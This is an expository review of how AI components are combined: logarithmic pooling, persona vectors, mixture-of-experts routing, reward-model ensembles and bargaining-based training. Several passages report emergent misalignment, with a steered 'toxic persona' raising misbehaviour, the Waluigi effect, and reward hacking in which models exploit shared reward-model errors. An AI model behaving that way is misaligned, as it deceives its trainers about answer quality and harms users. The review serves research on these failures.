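Logarithmic pooling also cannot benefit both of two differing members when there are only two outcomes. The pool's probability for an outcome always lies between the members' probabilities. If they give it 60 and 90 percent, the pool with equal weights gives it 79 percent, so the first member gains and the second loses. If they give it 30 and 90 percent, both lose. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit all the members, however many there are, with any weights as long as no member has all the weight. The proof constructs a case that resembles the assistant, in which the members share a favourite outcome and disagree about unlikely alternatives.

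For some sets of members, no choice of weights lets every member gain. Suppose three members each give 98 percent to a different outcome and 1 percent to each of the other two. Each gains only if the pool gives its favourite more than 98 percent, which is possible for at most one of them.

A bargain can also benefit a drive as a whole while harming a minority within it. Suppose A is an equal pool of two parts, one with probabilities of about 0.908, 0.091 and 0.001 and the other with 0.826, 0.083 and 0.092. Replacing A with these parts leaves the assistant's behaviour unchanged. A's welfare still rises from −0.358 to −0.318, but the first part's welfare falls from −0.312 to −0.381, because it gives refusing a probability of only about 0.001 and the pool refuses 3 percent of the time.

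### What the welfare measure rewards

Logarithmic pooling benefits both members of the assistant, but it cuts B's refusals and A's questions from 9 percent each to about 3 percent. This is poor protection if the designer included B for its refusals. The linear pool keeps refusals and questions at 5 percent each but gets a worse score. An assistant that always answered would raise both members' welfare to −0.105 and eliminate their second choices, A's questions and B's refusals.

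The measure in effect treats a member's most likely outcome as its goal and its other outcomes as mistakes. That is reasonable if B refuses by mistake, but wrong for a drive whose goal is a mixture of outcomes. For example, an animal that spends 90 percent of its time foraging and 9 percent drinking would not be better off foraging all the time.

One could instead measure how closely the pool matches its members, but the result depends on the direction of the comparison. The logarithmic pool minimises the weighted sum of KL(P‖P_i), which penalises the agent for doing things a member would rarely do. The linear pool minimises the weighted sum of KL(P_i‖P), which penalises the agent for rarely doing things a member would do. A drive that guards against disasters needs the first penalty, while a drive with an occasional need, such as thirst, may need the second.

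Neither pool completely overrides a member that has any weight, because changing that member's probabilities changes the pool's. This holds only if outcomes are drawn at random. If a developer sets the model to always pick the most likely token, logarithmic pooling becomes the ordinary weighted sum, which can completely override a drive.

### A benevolent persona and its opposite

Training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to get hostile behaviour out of it. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) offers an explanation. Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of the video game character Luigi. Lee, Kondor and Ngo derive a version of the effect from logarithmic pooling.

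Call the benevolent member Luigi. For each member, let v_i(o) be ln P_i(o) minus its average under the pool, so that v_i is positive for outcomes the member favours more than usual. A member is opposed to Luigi if the average of v_i × v_Luigi under the pool is negative. Now raise Luigi's weight by δ and leave the members themselves unchanged. Require that the pool's log-probabilities shift by at most ε, measured as a root mean square. Suppose also that only one member, Waluigi, is opposed to Luigi, and that no member on Luigi's side loses weight. For small changes, Waluigi's weight must then rise by at least about

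(δs² − εs) / c,

where s is the root mean square of v_Luigi, and c is the size of the negative average that makes Waluigi opposed. This is positive whenever ε is less than δs, that is, whenever behaviour changes less than Luigi's extra weight would change it by itself.

For example, suppose Luigi gives a helpful, a bland and a hostile reply probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, Waluigi gives them 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and a third member gives each 1/3. When Luigi and Waluigi have equal weights, their preferences cancel out and the pool gives each reply 1/3. If Luigi's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the pool's probabilities stay the same only if Waluigi's weight also rises from 0.2 to 0.3, which lowers the third member's weight by 0.2. If Waluigi's weight stays at 0.2, the probability of a helpful reply rises to 35.7 percent.

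Whether Waluigi must gain weight depends on the theorem's assumptions. Since the weights must add up to 1, Luigi and Waluigi can both gain weight only if another member loses it, and the bound holds in full only if that member is neutral towards Luigi. If a second benevolent persona lost weight instead, Waluigi's weight might not need to rise. Trainers who reinforce benevolence also usually want behaviour to change, and if it changes by as much as Luigi's extra weight implies, the theorem doesn't require Waluigi to gain weight.

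A further theorem suggests that deliberately bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it can reduce the probability of bad outcomes more than reinforcing Luigi alone, for the same small change in behaviour. This is because the new persona gives trainers another direction in which to adjust the model. The comparison doesn't count the change needed to bring Waluigi out.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo call their analysis a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have identified a mechanism in any particular model. The analysis assumes a finite set of outcomes and uses approximations that hold only for small changes. "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are names for components of a probability model, and these components need not correspond to any circuit or persona inside a trained network.

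### When a decomposition is a discovery

Another of their theorems shows why this caution is necessary. Any distribution that gives every outcome some probability is the logarithmic pool of any number of different members. For example, P is the equal-weight pool of any such distribution Q and a member proportional to P²/Q. The pool of A and B is therefore also the pool of one member that refuses 98 percent of the time and another that answers 99.9 percent of the time. The assistant's output is identical in both cases, so we can't tell from it which pair the assistant contains, or whether it contains separate members at all.

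A real drive inside a network should favour the same kind of outcome in many situations, and strengthening or weakening it should change the network's behaviour accordingly. Researchers have looked for internal structure in several places, and their findings meet these two criteria to different degrees.

### Policies in the inner layers

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The model normally converts only the final total into token probabilities. *Bottom-up Policy Optimization* (Tan, Wang et al., 2025) applies the same conversion after every layer to obtain a policy for each one. In the Qwen and Llama models examined, the early layers' policies spread probability over many tokens, and the top layers' policies put almost all of it on one. This narrowing was gradual in the Qwen models but happened abruptly in the last three layers of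 the Llama models.

They also trained these inner policies. For 30 steps, they rewarded the policy at layer 6 of a 36-layer Qwen model, then switched to ordinary GRPO on the whole model. This gave an average score of 58.5 on four mathematics tests, compared with 55.1 for GRPO throughout. Training layer 6 for longer lowered the average to 42.1 with 50 steps and 9.9 with 70.

Apart from a normalisation step, the final policy is the logarithmic pool of layer 6's policy and whatever the later layers add, because the residual stream is a sum. But any network with this architecture can be decomposed this way, even before training, and nothing in the results suggests that different layers have different goals. The early policies look more like unfinished drafts of the final one. In the 36-layer model, starting with layer 26 or layer 35 worked nearly as well as starting with layer 6, with averages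 of 58.0 and 58.3. But in a larger Qwen model, layer 6 beat the two alternatives by about 6 and 13 points.

### Voices in reasoning traces

Some models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and parts of it read like an argument between several people. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) collected reasoning traces on 8,262 problems from two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from four models not trained to reason this way. They used another language model to look for conversational behaviour in the traces. After controlling for trace length, the share of traces in which the model posed and answered its own questions was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model. The share in which it shifted perspective was about 21 points higher.

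The judge also estimated how many voices each trace contained and which voice each word belonged to. To test the judge, Kim and colleagues gave it 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82 percent of words to the right speaker when there were two speakers, and 69 percent when there were four. However, every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how often the judge would find several voices in the notes of one person thinking aloud.

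An experiment on a smaller model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gives stronger evidence that the conversational style matters. Kim and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features. One feature responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". When they strengthened it, accuracy on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and the model questioned and contradicted itself more. Pushing the feature the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent.

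They then trained a small Qwen model on the same kind of puzzle, and conversational behaviour increased even though they rewarded only correct answers and format. By step 120 the judge identified two personas, one that worked by trial and error and one that reflected on whether the puzzle was solvable. Reconciliation between viewpoints hardly increased, which suggests the approaches competed without merging.

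The models seem to have learned to argue with themselves because it helps them find right answers. The voices in their reasoning differ in method and temperament, but they all serve the goal of solving the problem. A critic that keeps rechecking the arithmetic doesn't compete with that goal the way fatigue competes with hunger. The experiments also don't show that the same voice recurs across problems with the same preferences. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion.

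### Persona directions

Persona directions come closer to being drives. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that "persona" has no precise definition yet for language models, and uses the word for a behavioural disposition, which is close to a standing tendency. Researchers represent a persona as a direction in the model's internal activity. To find the direction for altruism, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) records a Qwen model's activity during altruistic and non-altruistic answers to the same questions and averages the differences. Experimenters can then change the model's behaviour by adding this average to its activity or subtracting it.

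Adding such a vector just before the softmax would change each token's logit by a fixed amount, so the vector would act like one more member of a logarithmic pool. But experimenters usually add it in an earlier layer, and later layers can transform it before it reaches the output.

The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to identify a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening this feature amplified the misbehaviour, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour. Further training on a small amount of harmless data, even on unrelated subjects, could reverse the misalignment.

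Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended this work to four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. By steering single features, they raised the misalignment rate of well-behaved models to as much as 62 percent and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

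These features affect behaviour in many contexts and respond to intervention, so unlike inner-layer policies, they count as discovered parts. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls persona vectors "gateway features" because they influence much of what happens later in the network. On its account, training on insecure code shifts the whole persona because that is easier than learning the narrow habit alone.

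Even so, researchers can't count drives by counting directions, because two directions may affect the same tendency. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that directions for critical roles such as a sceptic reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. Selected roles achieved 68 percent of the effect of a purpose-built direction in a Gemma model and 98 percent in a Qwen model, although their directions had little geometric similarity to the purpose-built one. The paper cautions that this geometric separation does not establish that the mechanisms are distinct.

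A pool would give every persona some influence at every step, but it is also unclear whether a model's personas are active at the same time. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a model's default assistant persona to a single direction, and finds that the model's position along it is "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompts can push the model away from the assistant end, and some ordinary conversations make it drift. If the model mostly moves from one persona to another, a persona may have little influence on decisions made while the model is elsewhere on the axis.

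### Evidence for one value system

*Utility Engineering* (2025) studies models' choices instead of their internal activity. It had 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary language models choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models were less often indifferent, and their choices fitted a single utility function more closely. In the largest models, the probability of a preference cycle was below 1 percent, compared with 25 percent if each choice were made by coin toss.

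This suggests that large models have something like a single value system, although *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) says it is still debated whether AI systems have values at all. A model might also choose just as consistently in a different persona but express different values, so testing one persona can't show that the model has only one set of values.

Consistent choices do not show that the model has only one drive. The rarity of cycles is evidence that drives don't settle each comparison by majority vote, and the decline in indifference is weaker evidence that they don't form a committee with vetoes. But if several drives add their scores with fixed weights, the total is a utility function, as in Harsanyi's theorem. A logarithmic pool with fixed members and weights works the same way, since it adds log-probabilities. The model's choices could therefore fit one utility function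 very well even if that function combined a dozen drives and gave one of them almost no influence.

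## Mixture-of-experts routers and ensembles

Engineers deliberately build separate parts into some networks, so nobody has to infer those parts from the model's behaviour. Most of the leading open language models of 2026 have a mixture-of-experts design, according to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026). Many of their layers hold a large set of subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters than it uses on any one token. The router is an aggregation rule that lets only a few experts act at a time, and without a correction it can permanently exclude some of them.

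### How a router comes to favour a few experts

The router gives each expert a score s for how well it suits the current token. It selects the K experts with the highest scores, multiplies each one's output by its score, and adds the results to the token's representation u:

h = u + s_1 E_1(u) + … + s_K E_K(u).

Suppose a layer has four experts and selects one per token. At the start of training, random differences give expert A the top score on 30 percent of tokens and expert D on 20 percent. Collapse then proceeds like this:

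1. A trains on half as many tokens again as D, so it improves faster.
2. When A's output helps the model predict the text, training raises A's score. Experts that the router didn't select get no such feedback.
3. A's higher score wins it some tokens that used to go to the others.
4. In the next batch A trains on a larger share still, and the gap widens.

D was only unlucky at the start, but after enough rounds it really is the worse expert. The same thing happened in the "shortcut lock-in" of the model learning mathematics, where the neglected reward had fewer and fewer right answers to reinforce. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) mentions a second problem, that busy experts become bottlenecks. Developers of very large models spread the experts over many chips, and one overloaded chip holds up the rest. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large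 Language Models* (2026) points out that preventing collapse and evening out the hardware load are different aims, because the model may need its experts to specialise unevenly.

### Three ways to balance the load

The older remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty that developers add to the training objective:

α (f_1 P_1 + … + f_N P_N).

Here f_i is expert i's number of tokens divided by its fair share, P_i is its average score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the four experts' scores add up to 1 and the load is even, every f is 1 and every P is 0.25, so the sum is 1. If A gets 70 percent of the tokens with an average score of 0.7, and the others get 10 percent each with an average of 0.1, the sum is 2.08. Because f is a count, training can reduce the sum only through the scores, and it pushes A's score down seven times as hard as each of the others.

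The auxiliary loss pushes the router to balance load across experts, which has nothing to do with predicting text. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, found that a small weight α on this loss let the router collapse, while a large one made the model notably worse. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) describes the same conflict between load balancing and text prediction.

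Expert-choice routing reverses the selection, so each expert takes the c tokens for which its scores are highest, where c = KT/N for T tokens and N experts. With 1,000 tokens, four experts and K = 1, each expert gets 250. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that this guarantees balance across experts without any penalty. Tokens have no such guarantee. According to *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023), several experts often pick the same token while other tokens get no expert.

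This method causes a worse problem in a model that writes from left to right, because whether an expert takes a token depends on which other tokens are competing for the place, including later ones. During training, the routing leaks information about the words the model is meant to predict. Wang and colleagues calculate that a nine-layer model with 16 experts, two per token on average, could leak 50 bits per token, which is enough to identify the next token.

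Their own method, which they developed at the company DeepSeek, gives each expert a bias b that starts at zero. The router selects the experts with the highest s + b, but still multiplies their outputs by s alone. After each batch, every bias moves by a small fixed step u:

b_i ← b_i + u × sign(average load − load of expert i).

The table shows one update with u = 0.001, the value they settled on, followed by the routing of one new token.

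| Expert | Tokens in the last batch | New bias | Score on the new token | Score plus bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | −0.001 | 0.600 | 0.599 |
| B | 300 | −0.001 | 0.450 | 0.449 |
| C | 200 | +0.001 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| D | 100 | +0.001 | 0.599 | 0.600 |

The biases move the token from A to D, which gives D something to learn from. The layer multiplies D's output by 0.599, so the bias doesn't inflate D's contribution to the answer. The first tokens the biases reroute are near-ties like this one, where the model loses little by using the second-ranked expert.

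The method resembles the credit rule for sharing a run of decisions, since both keep a running account that favours whichever member has had too few turns. Unlike the credit rule, it raises D's bias by the same step as C's, although D is further behind. Wang and colleagues also tried steps proportional to the shortfall, which slightly improved the balance but not the model's predictions.

They compared the bias with an auxiliary loss in models trained from scratch. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

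| Model size | Method | Busiest expert's excess over its fair share | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Auxiliary loss | 72% | 9.56 |
| 1 billion parameters | Bias | 4% | 9.50 |
| 3 billion parameters | Auxiliary loss | 52% | 7.97 |
| 3 billion parameters | Bias | 4% | 7.92 |

The bias improves quality only slightly. Its main benefit is that it keeps the load nearly even without lowering quality, and most recent open models have adopted it. Hernanz lists DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6 among them, some of which also use a small auxiliary loss.

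### Loads that stay uneven

Balance can still fail in individual layers. Hernanz cites the report on Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model trained with both the bias and an auxiliary loss. The busiest expert in its first mixture-of-experts layer received 4.8 times its fair share early in training and about 12 times by the time the model had seen 12 trillion tokens. The median layer stayed near 1.2. The developers of MiMo-V2.6 froze the router during reinforcement learning after one expert reached 16 times its fair share.

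Hernanz's own experiments suggest that experts can be overloaded when the router's inputs share a large component. They compare two optimisers, the algorithms that turn training signals into changes to a network's weights, in models with 55 million and 108 million active parameters. Under the newer one, Muon, the inputs to the first router had such a component, which gave the same experts a head start on every token. The bias changes in small fixed increments, so it can correct slow drift but lags behind a preference that all tokens acquire at once. It took hundreds of steps to cancel the head start, and meanwhile the busiest expert averaged four to seven times its fair share. Subtracting the average input before routing removed the overload in the first 3,000 steps and changed the training loss by less than 0.003.

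### Whether forced balance prevents specialisation

*LoRA-Mixer* (2025) argues that if every expert must do the same amount of work, all of them will learn the same things. It derives that a penalty equal to the sum of the squared average routing probabilities has only one minimum, where all the averages are equal, and concludes that such losses hinder specialisation.

The derivation is correct, but equal averages don't require equal treatment of each token. If a batch contains 100 tokens each of code, mathematics, law and fiction, four experts can take one subject each and carry equal loads. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves more generally that perfect balance and strong specialisation can coexist. The proof doesn't show that training will produce such an arrangement.

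Whether experts can specialise depends largely on how many tokens the developers balance over. If they enforce balance within a small batch that contains only code, each of the four experts must take a quarter of the code, and none can specialise in it. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) identified this as a fault in common training setups, which compute the loss separately for each small batch. Qwen3 balances over the whole batch instead, and DeepSeek-V3 uses the bias. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) reports that both approaches lead to marked specialisation by subject.

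Developers can also reward specialisation directly. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) added two losses for this purpose to the auxiliary loss, and the balance hardly changed. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, imbalance settled at 2.48 whenever the auxiliary loss was present and at 6.14 without it.

Forced balance allows specialisation but restricts which specialists can exist. With four experts, if 70 percent of the text is code and the other three subjects make up 10 percent each, a perfectly even load gives code the equivalent of 2.8 experts and leaves 1.2 for everything else. An expert that handled only a subject making up 1 percent of the text would count as underused, so its bias would rise until it received a quarter of the tokens, nearly all of them on other subjects.

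This is the wrong kind of protection for a drive that is seldom active. A robot's drive to avoid damage needs to control what the robot does at a staircase, and controlling a quarter of all the robot's decisions would not make up for failing to control that one.

### Equal use without equal influence

Nobody has shown that experts have goals. They all learn from the same objective, and an expert for code differs from one for law in its skills rather than its goals. Load balancing is therefore evidence about how to keep a component from deteriorating through disuse, which matters for any drive that learns, but not about how to resolve conflicts between goals.

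Equal use doesn't guarantee equal influence, even over the model's output. Hernanz describes Jin and colleagues' model of about 60 billion parameters, whose routers send every token to 8 of 768 experts and use the bias to keep expert use balanced. With the standard optimiser, the weights of the experts in the lowest of these layers shrank until switching those experts off barely changed the model. With Muon, the weights did not shrink, but switching the experts off still made little difference. The router kept sending tokens to experts that contributed almost nothing. A rule that guarantees a drive a share of turns could fail in the same way if the drive's turns come when little depends on them.

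### Several reward models for one language model

An ensemble runs all its members on every input and combines their outputs, so no member is left out. Aggregation has been studied most in ensembles of reward models, which are networks trained on human comparisons to score a language model's answers. Developers then train the language model to earn high scores. With only one reward model, the language model tends to learn to produce answers that the reward model scores too highly, which is called reward hacking. Using several reward models might help because some may score an answer correctly when others don't.

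In the invented example below, five reward models score four answers. The last column shows the mean score minus half the variance, so disagreement between the models lowers it.

| Answer | Scores | Prefer it to the sound answer | Mean | Minimum | Mean less half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 6, 6, 6, 5, 5 | – | 5.6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| One model overrates it | 5, 5, 5, 4, 10 | 1 of 5 | 5.8 | 4 | 3.5 |
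| One model detects a fault | 8, 8, 8, 8, 1 | 4 of 5 | 6.6 | 1 | 2.7 |
| All models overrate it | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 5 of 5 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

Under the mean, one mistaken model is enough to make the second answer beat the sound one. A majority vote resists that error but overrides the lone model that detects a fault. The minimum and the disagreement penalty handle both cases because one low score can defeat an answer despite high scores from other models, which gives each reward model something close to a veto. However, neither rule distinguishes correct objections from mistaken ones, and no rule in the table helps with the last answer.

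Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were the first to test these rules systematically for language models. A large reward model stood in for true human preferences and labelled the data for ensembles of five smaller ones. To imitate human disagreement, they also ran a version with a quarter of the labels wrong. In one experiment, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers per prompt and the ensemble picked the best. All the ensemble rules beat the average single reward model, by about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, using the mean eventually led to worse choices as the number of candidates grew, while using the minimum or the variance penalty did not.

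When the language model was trained by reinforcement learning instead, the two cautious rules reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty for drifting away from the original model stopped the reward hacking without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and performance suffered.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using preference data from human annotators. Their paper also shows that the scale problem arises because training on comparisons fixes only the difference between two answers' scores, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a given prompt. A model that added a large negative constant would always supply the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained each model to keep the sum of the two scores in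 a pair close to zero before they took medians or minimums.

After that correction, the choice of rule mattered little. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum did worst overall. How the ensemble members differed mattered more. In some ensembles the models shared their pretraining and differed only in the final stage of training, while in others each model was pretrained separately with a different random seed. When the largest models picked the best of many summaries, their choices beat the original model's summaries 90 percent of the time with separately pretrained members, 87.3 percent with shared pretraining and 85.3 percent with a single reward model.

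The rules themselves turn out to be close relatives. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, arrive at the formula that Montero and colleagues used for competing rewards,

−β ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r stands for the members' scores. The result moves from the mean to the minimum as β shrinks. Expanding the formula and keeping only the first two terms gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the last column of the table when β is 1.

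The full formula gives the second answer 4.9, which is more sensible than the 3.5 from the variance penalty, a result lower than any of the five models' own scores. The variance penalty lowers the result as much for one unusually high score as for one low score equally far from the mean. In the full formula, a low score pulls the result down much more than an equally distant high score pulls it up.

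### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein and colleagues found several reward hacks that every member of an ensemble of reward models scored highly. In their training data for a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of the answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly 50 percent were. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and lost many of their numbers when it was for factual accuracy. The reward models had all extrapolated in the same wrong direction, so a cautious rule had no disagreement to penalise.

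Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove this pattern in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. If developers average n independently trained reward models, the quality of the resulting language model approaches a limit as n grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many reward models halves it. But the limit is the quality reached by training on the average of all the reward models the developers could have trained, and that average retains any bias the models share.

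An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) showed such a limit. Four language models from different developers judged a model's solutions to school mathematics problems, and the average of their judgements served as the reward. Accuracy improved at first but fell with longer training, while the average judgement kept rising. Checking whether an ensemble's members agree can't reveal this danger. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that estimating the risk from shared errors requires information from outside the ensemble.

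Voting has the same weakness. Condorcet's jury theorem promises that a large majority of independent voters, each right more often than not, will almost certainly be right. If each of N voters is right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between them, the share of correct votes has the variance

p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N,

as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) explains. With no correlation this shrinks towards zero as voters join. Otherwise it never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine language models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones and did not meaningfully beat its best member. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6.

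It is less clear how to find judges that err differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more correlated when the models shared a developer or architecture, and also when they were more accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Its best panels mixed frontier models with open-weight ones.

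*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that the majority answer was correct on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was correct on 98.4 percent, so on about 14 percent of the questions a correct minority was outvoted. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so a mistaken majority looked just like a correct one. Giving every minority more weight would not have helped much, because the votes gave no way to tell when the minority was right.

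### Bargaining over each training step

Reward models in an ensemble are supposed to measure the same thing, but a single network often has to learn several different tasks, and the conflict between those tasks resembles the conflict between drives. For each task, training computes a gradient, the direction of change in the network's weights that would improve that task fastest. The usual method adds these gradients, so a task with a large gradient can dominate the total.

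Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treat the tasks as players who must agree on each update. To a first approximation, task i gains g_i · Δ from an update Δ, where g_i is the direction of fastest improvement. If the tasks don't agree, the weights stay as they are, so the disagreement point is zero. Among all updates of a limited size, their method, Nash-MTL, takes the one with the highest product of gains, as Nash's rule requires. This update is a weighted sum of the g_i, with positive weights α_i that satisfy

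α_i × (g_i · Δ) = 1 for every task.

Suppose a network has two weights. Task 1 improves fastest in the direction (10, 0) and task 2 in the direction (−0.6, 0.8), so the first gradient is ten times as long and the two partly conflict. Each row of the table shows an update of length 1.

| Update | Gain for task 1 | Gain for task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 alone | 10.0 | −0.6 |
| Sum of the gradients | 9.96 | −0.53 |
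| Nash-MTL | 4.47 | 0.45 |
| Task 2 alone | −6.0 | 1.0 |

Adding the two gradients gives nearly the same update as following task 1's gradient alone, and it makes task 2 worse. Under Nash-MTL, task 2 gets ten times the weight of task 1, and each task gets 45 percent of the gain it could have had alone. Multiplying one task's scores by ten would not change the direction of the update. With two tasks, the method amounts to scaling both gradients to the same length before adding them. With more than two, it also gives extra weight to a task that the others hinder.

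Navon and colleagues tested Nash-MTL on a simulated robot arm that had to learn ten skills, such as pressing a button and opening a window. It succeeded 91 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for an ordinary shared network and 90 percent for ten separate networks. On a benchmark with 11 properties of molecules, every shared network did worse than separate ones. Errors were on average 178 percent higher with summed losses, 78 percent higher with the much simpler method of summing the logarithms of the losses, and 62 percent higher with Nash-MTL. The logarithm method is also unaffected by the scale of the losses but involves no bargaining, so most of the improvement on this benchmark probably came from solving the scale problem.

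Bargaining is slow because it needs a separate gradient for every task at every step. On the robot arm, training took 40.7 seconds per episode instead of 7.3. Recomputing the weights once every 100 steps cut this to 7.9 seconds, with a success rate of 87 percent.

This bargain gives all tasks equal standing, which may not be what a designer wants. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) uses the weighted version of Nash's rule, so that some tasks count for more. Whatever the task weights, the guarantee covers only small steps from the network's current parameters. Every step must help every task, so training stops once no such step exists, even if one task is still doing badly.

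### Merging experts by bargaining

Researchers have since applied the same equations to mixture-of-experts models. Developers sometimes merge a layer's experts into one, for example to save memory, usually by averaging their weights. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining*, start from a base expert and use the direction from its weights to those of each other expert in place of a task's gradient. They then move the merged expert in the direction that maximises the product of the gains.

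An expert gains here when the merged network's weights move towards its own, but closer weights don't ensure that the expert's particular skill survives the merger. The method did better than the earlier ones on a range of small models. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy was 77.8 percent, compared with 75.8 percent for the closest earlier method.

The evidence is weaker for large models. With bargaining and no further training, the score of DeepSeek-MoE, which has 16 billion parameters, rose from 44.77 to 44.92 on a broad test of knowledge. Replacing the zero disagreement point with the result of plain averaging made almost no difference. Solving the bargaining equations with 40 iterations instead of 5 changed the score by 0.32 points, about twice the gain attributed to bargaining. These results therefore can't show that bargaining protected anything that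 averaging would have lost.
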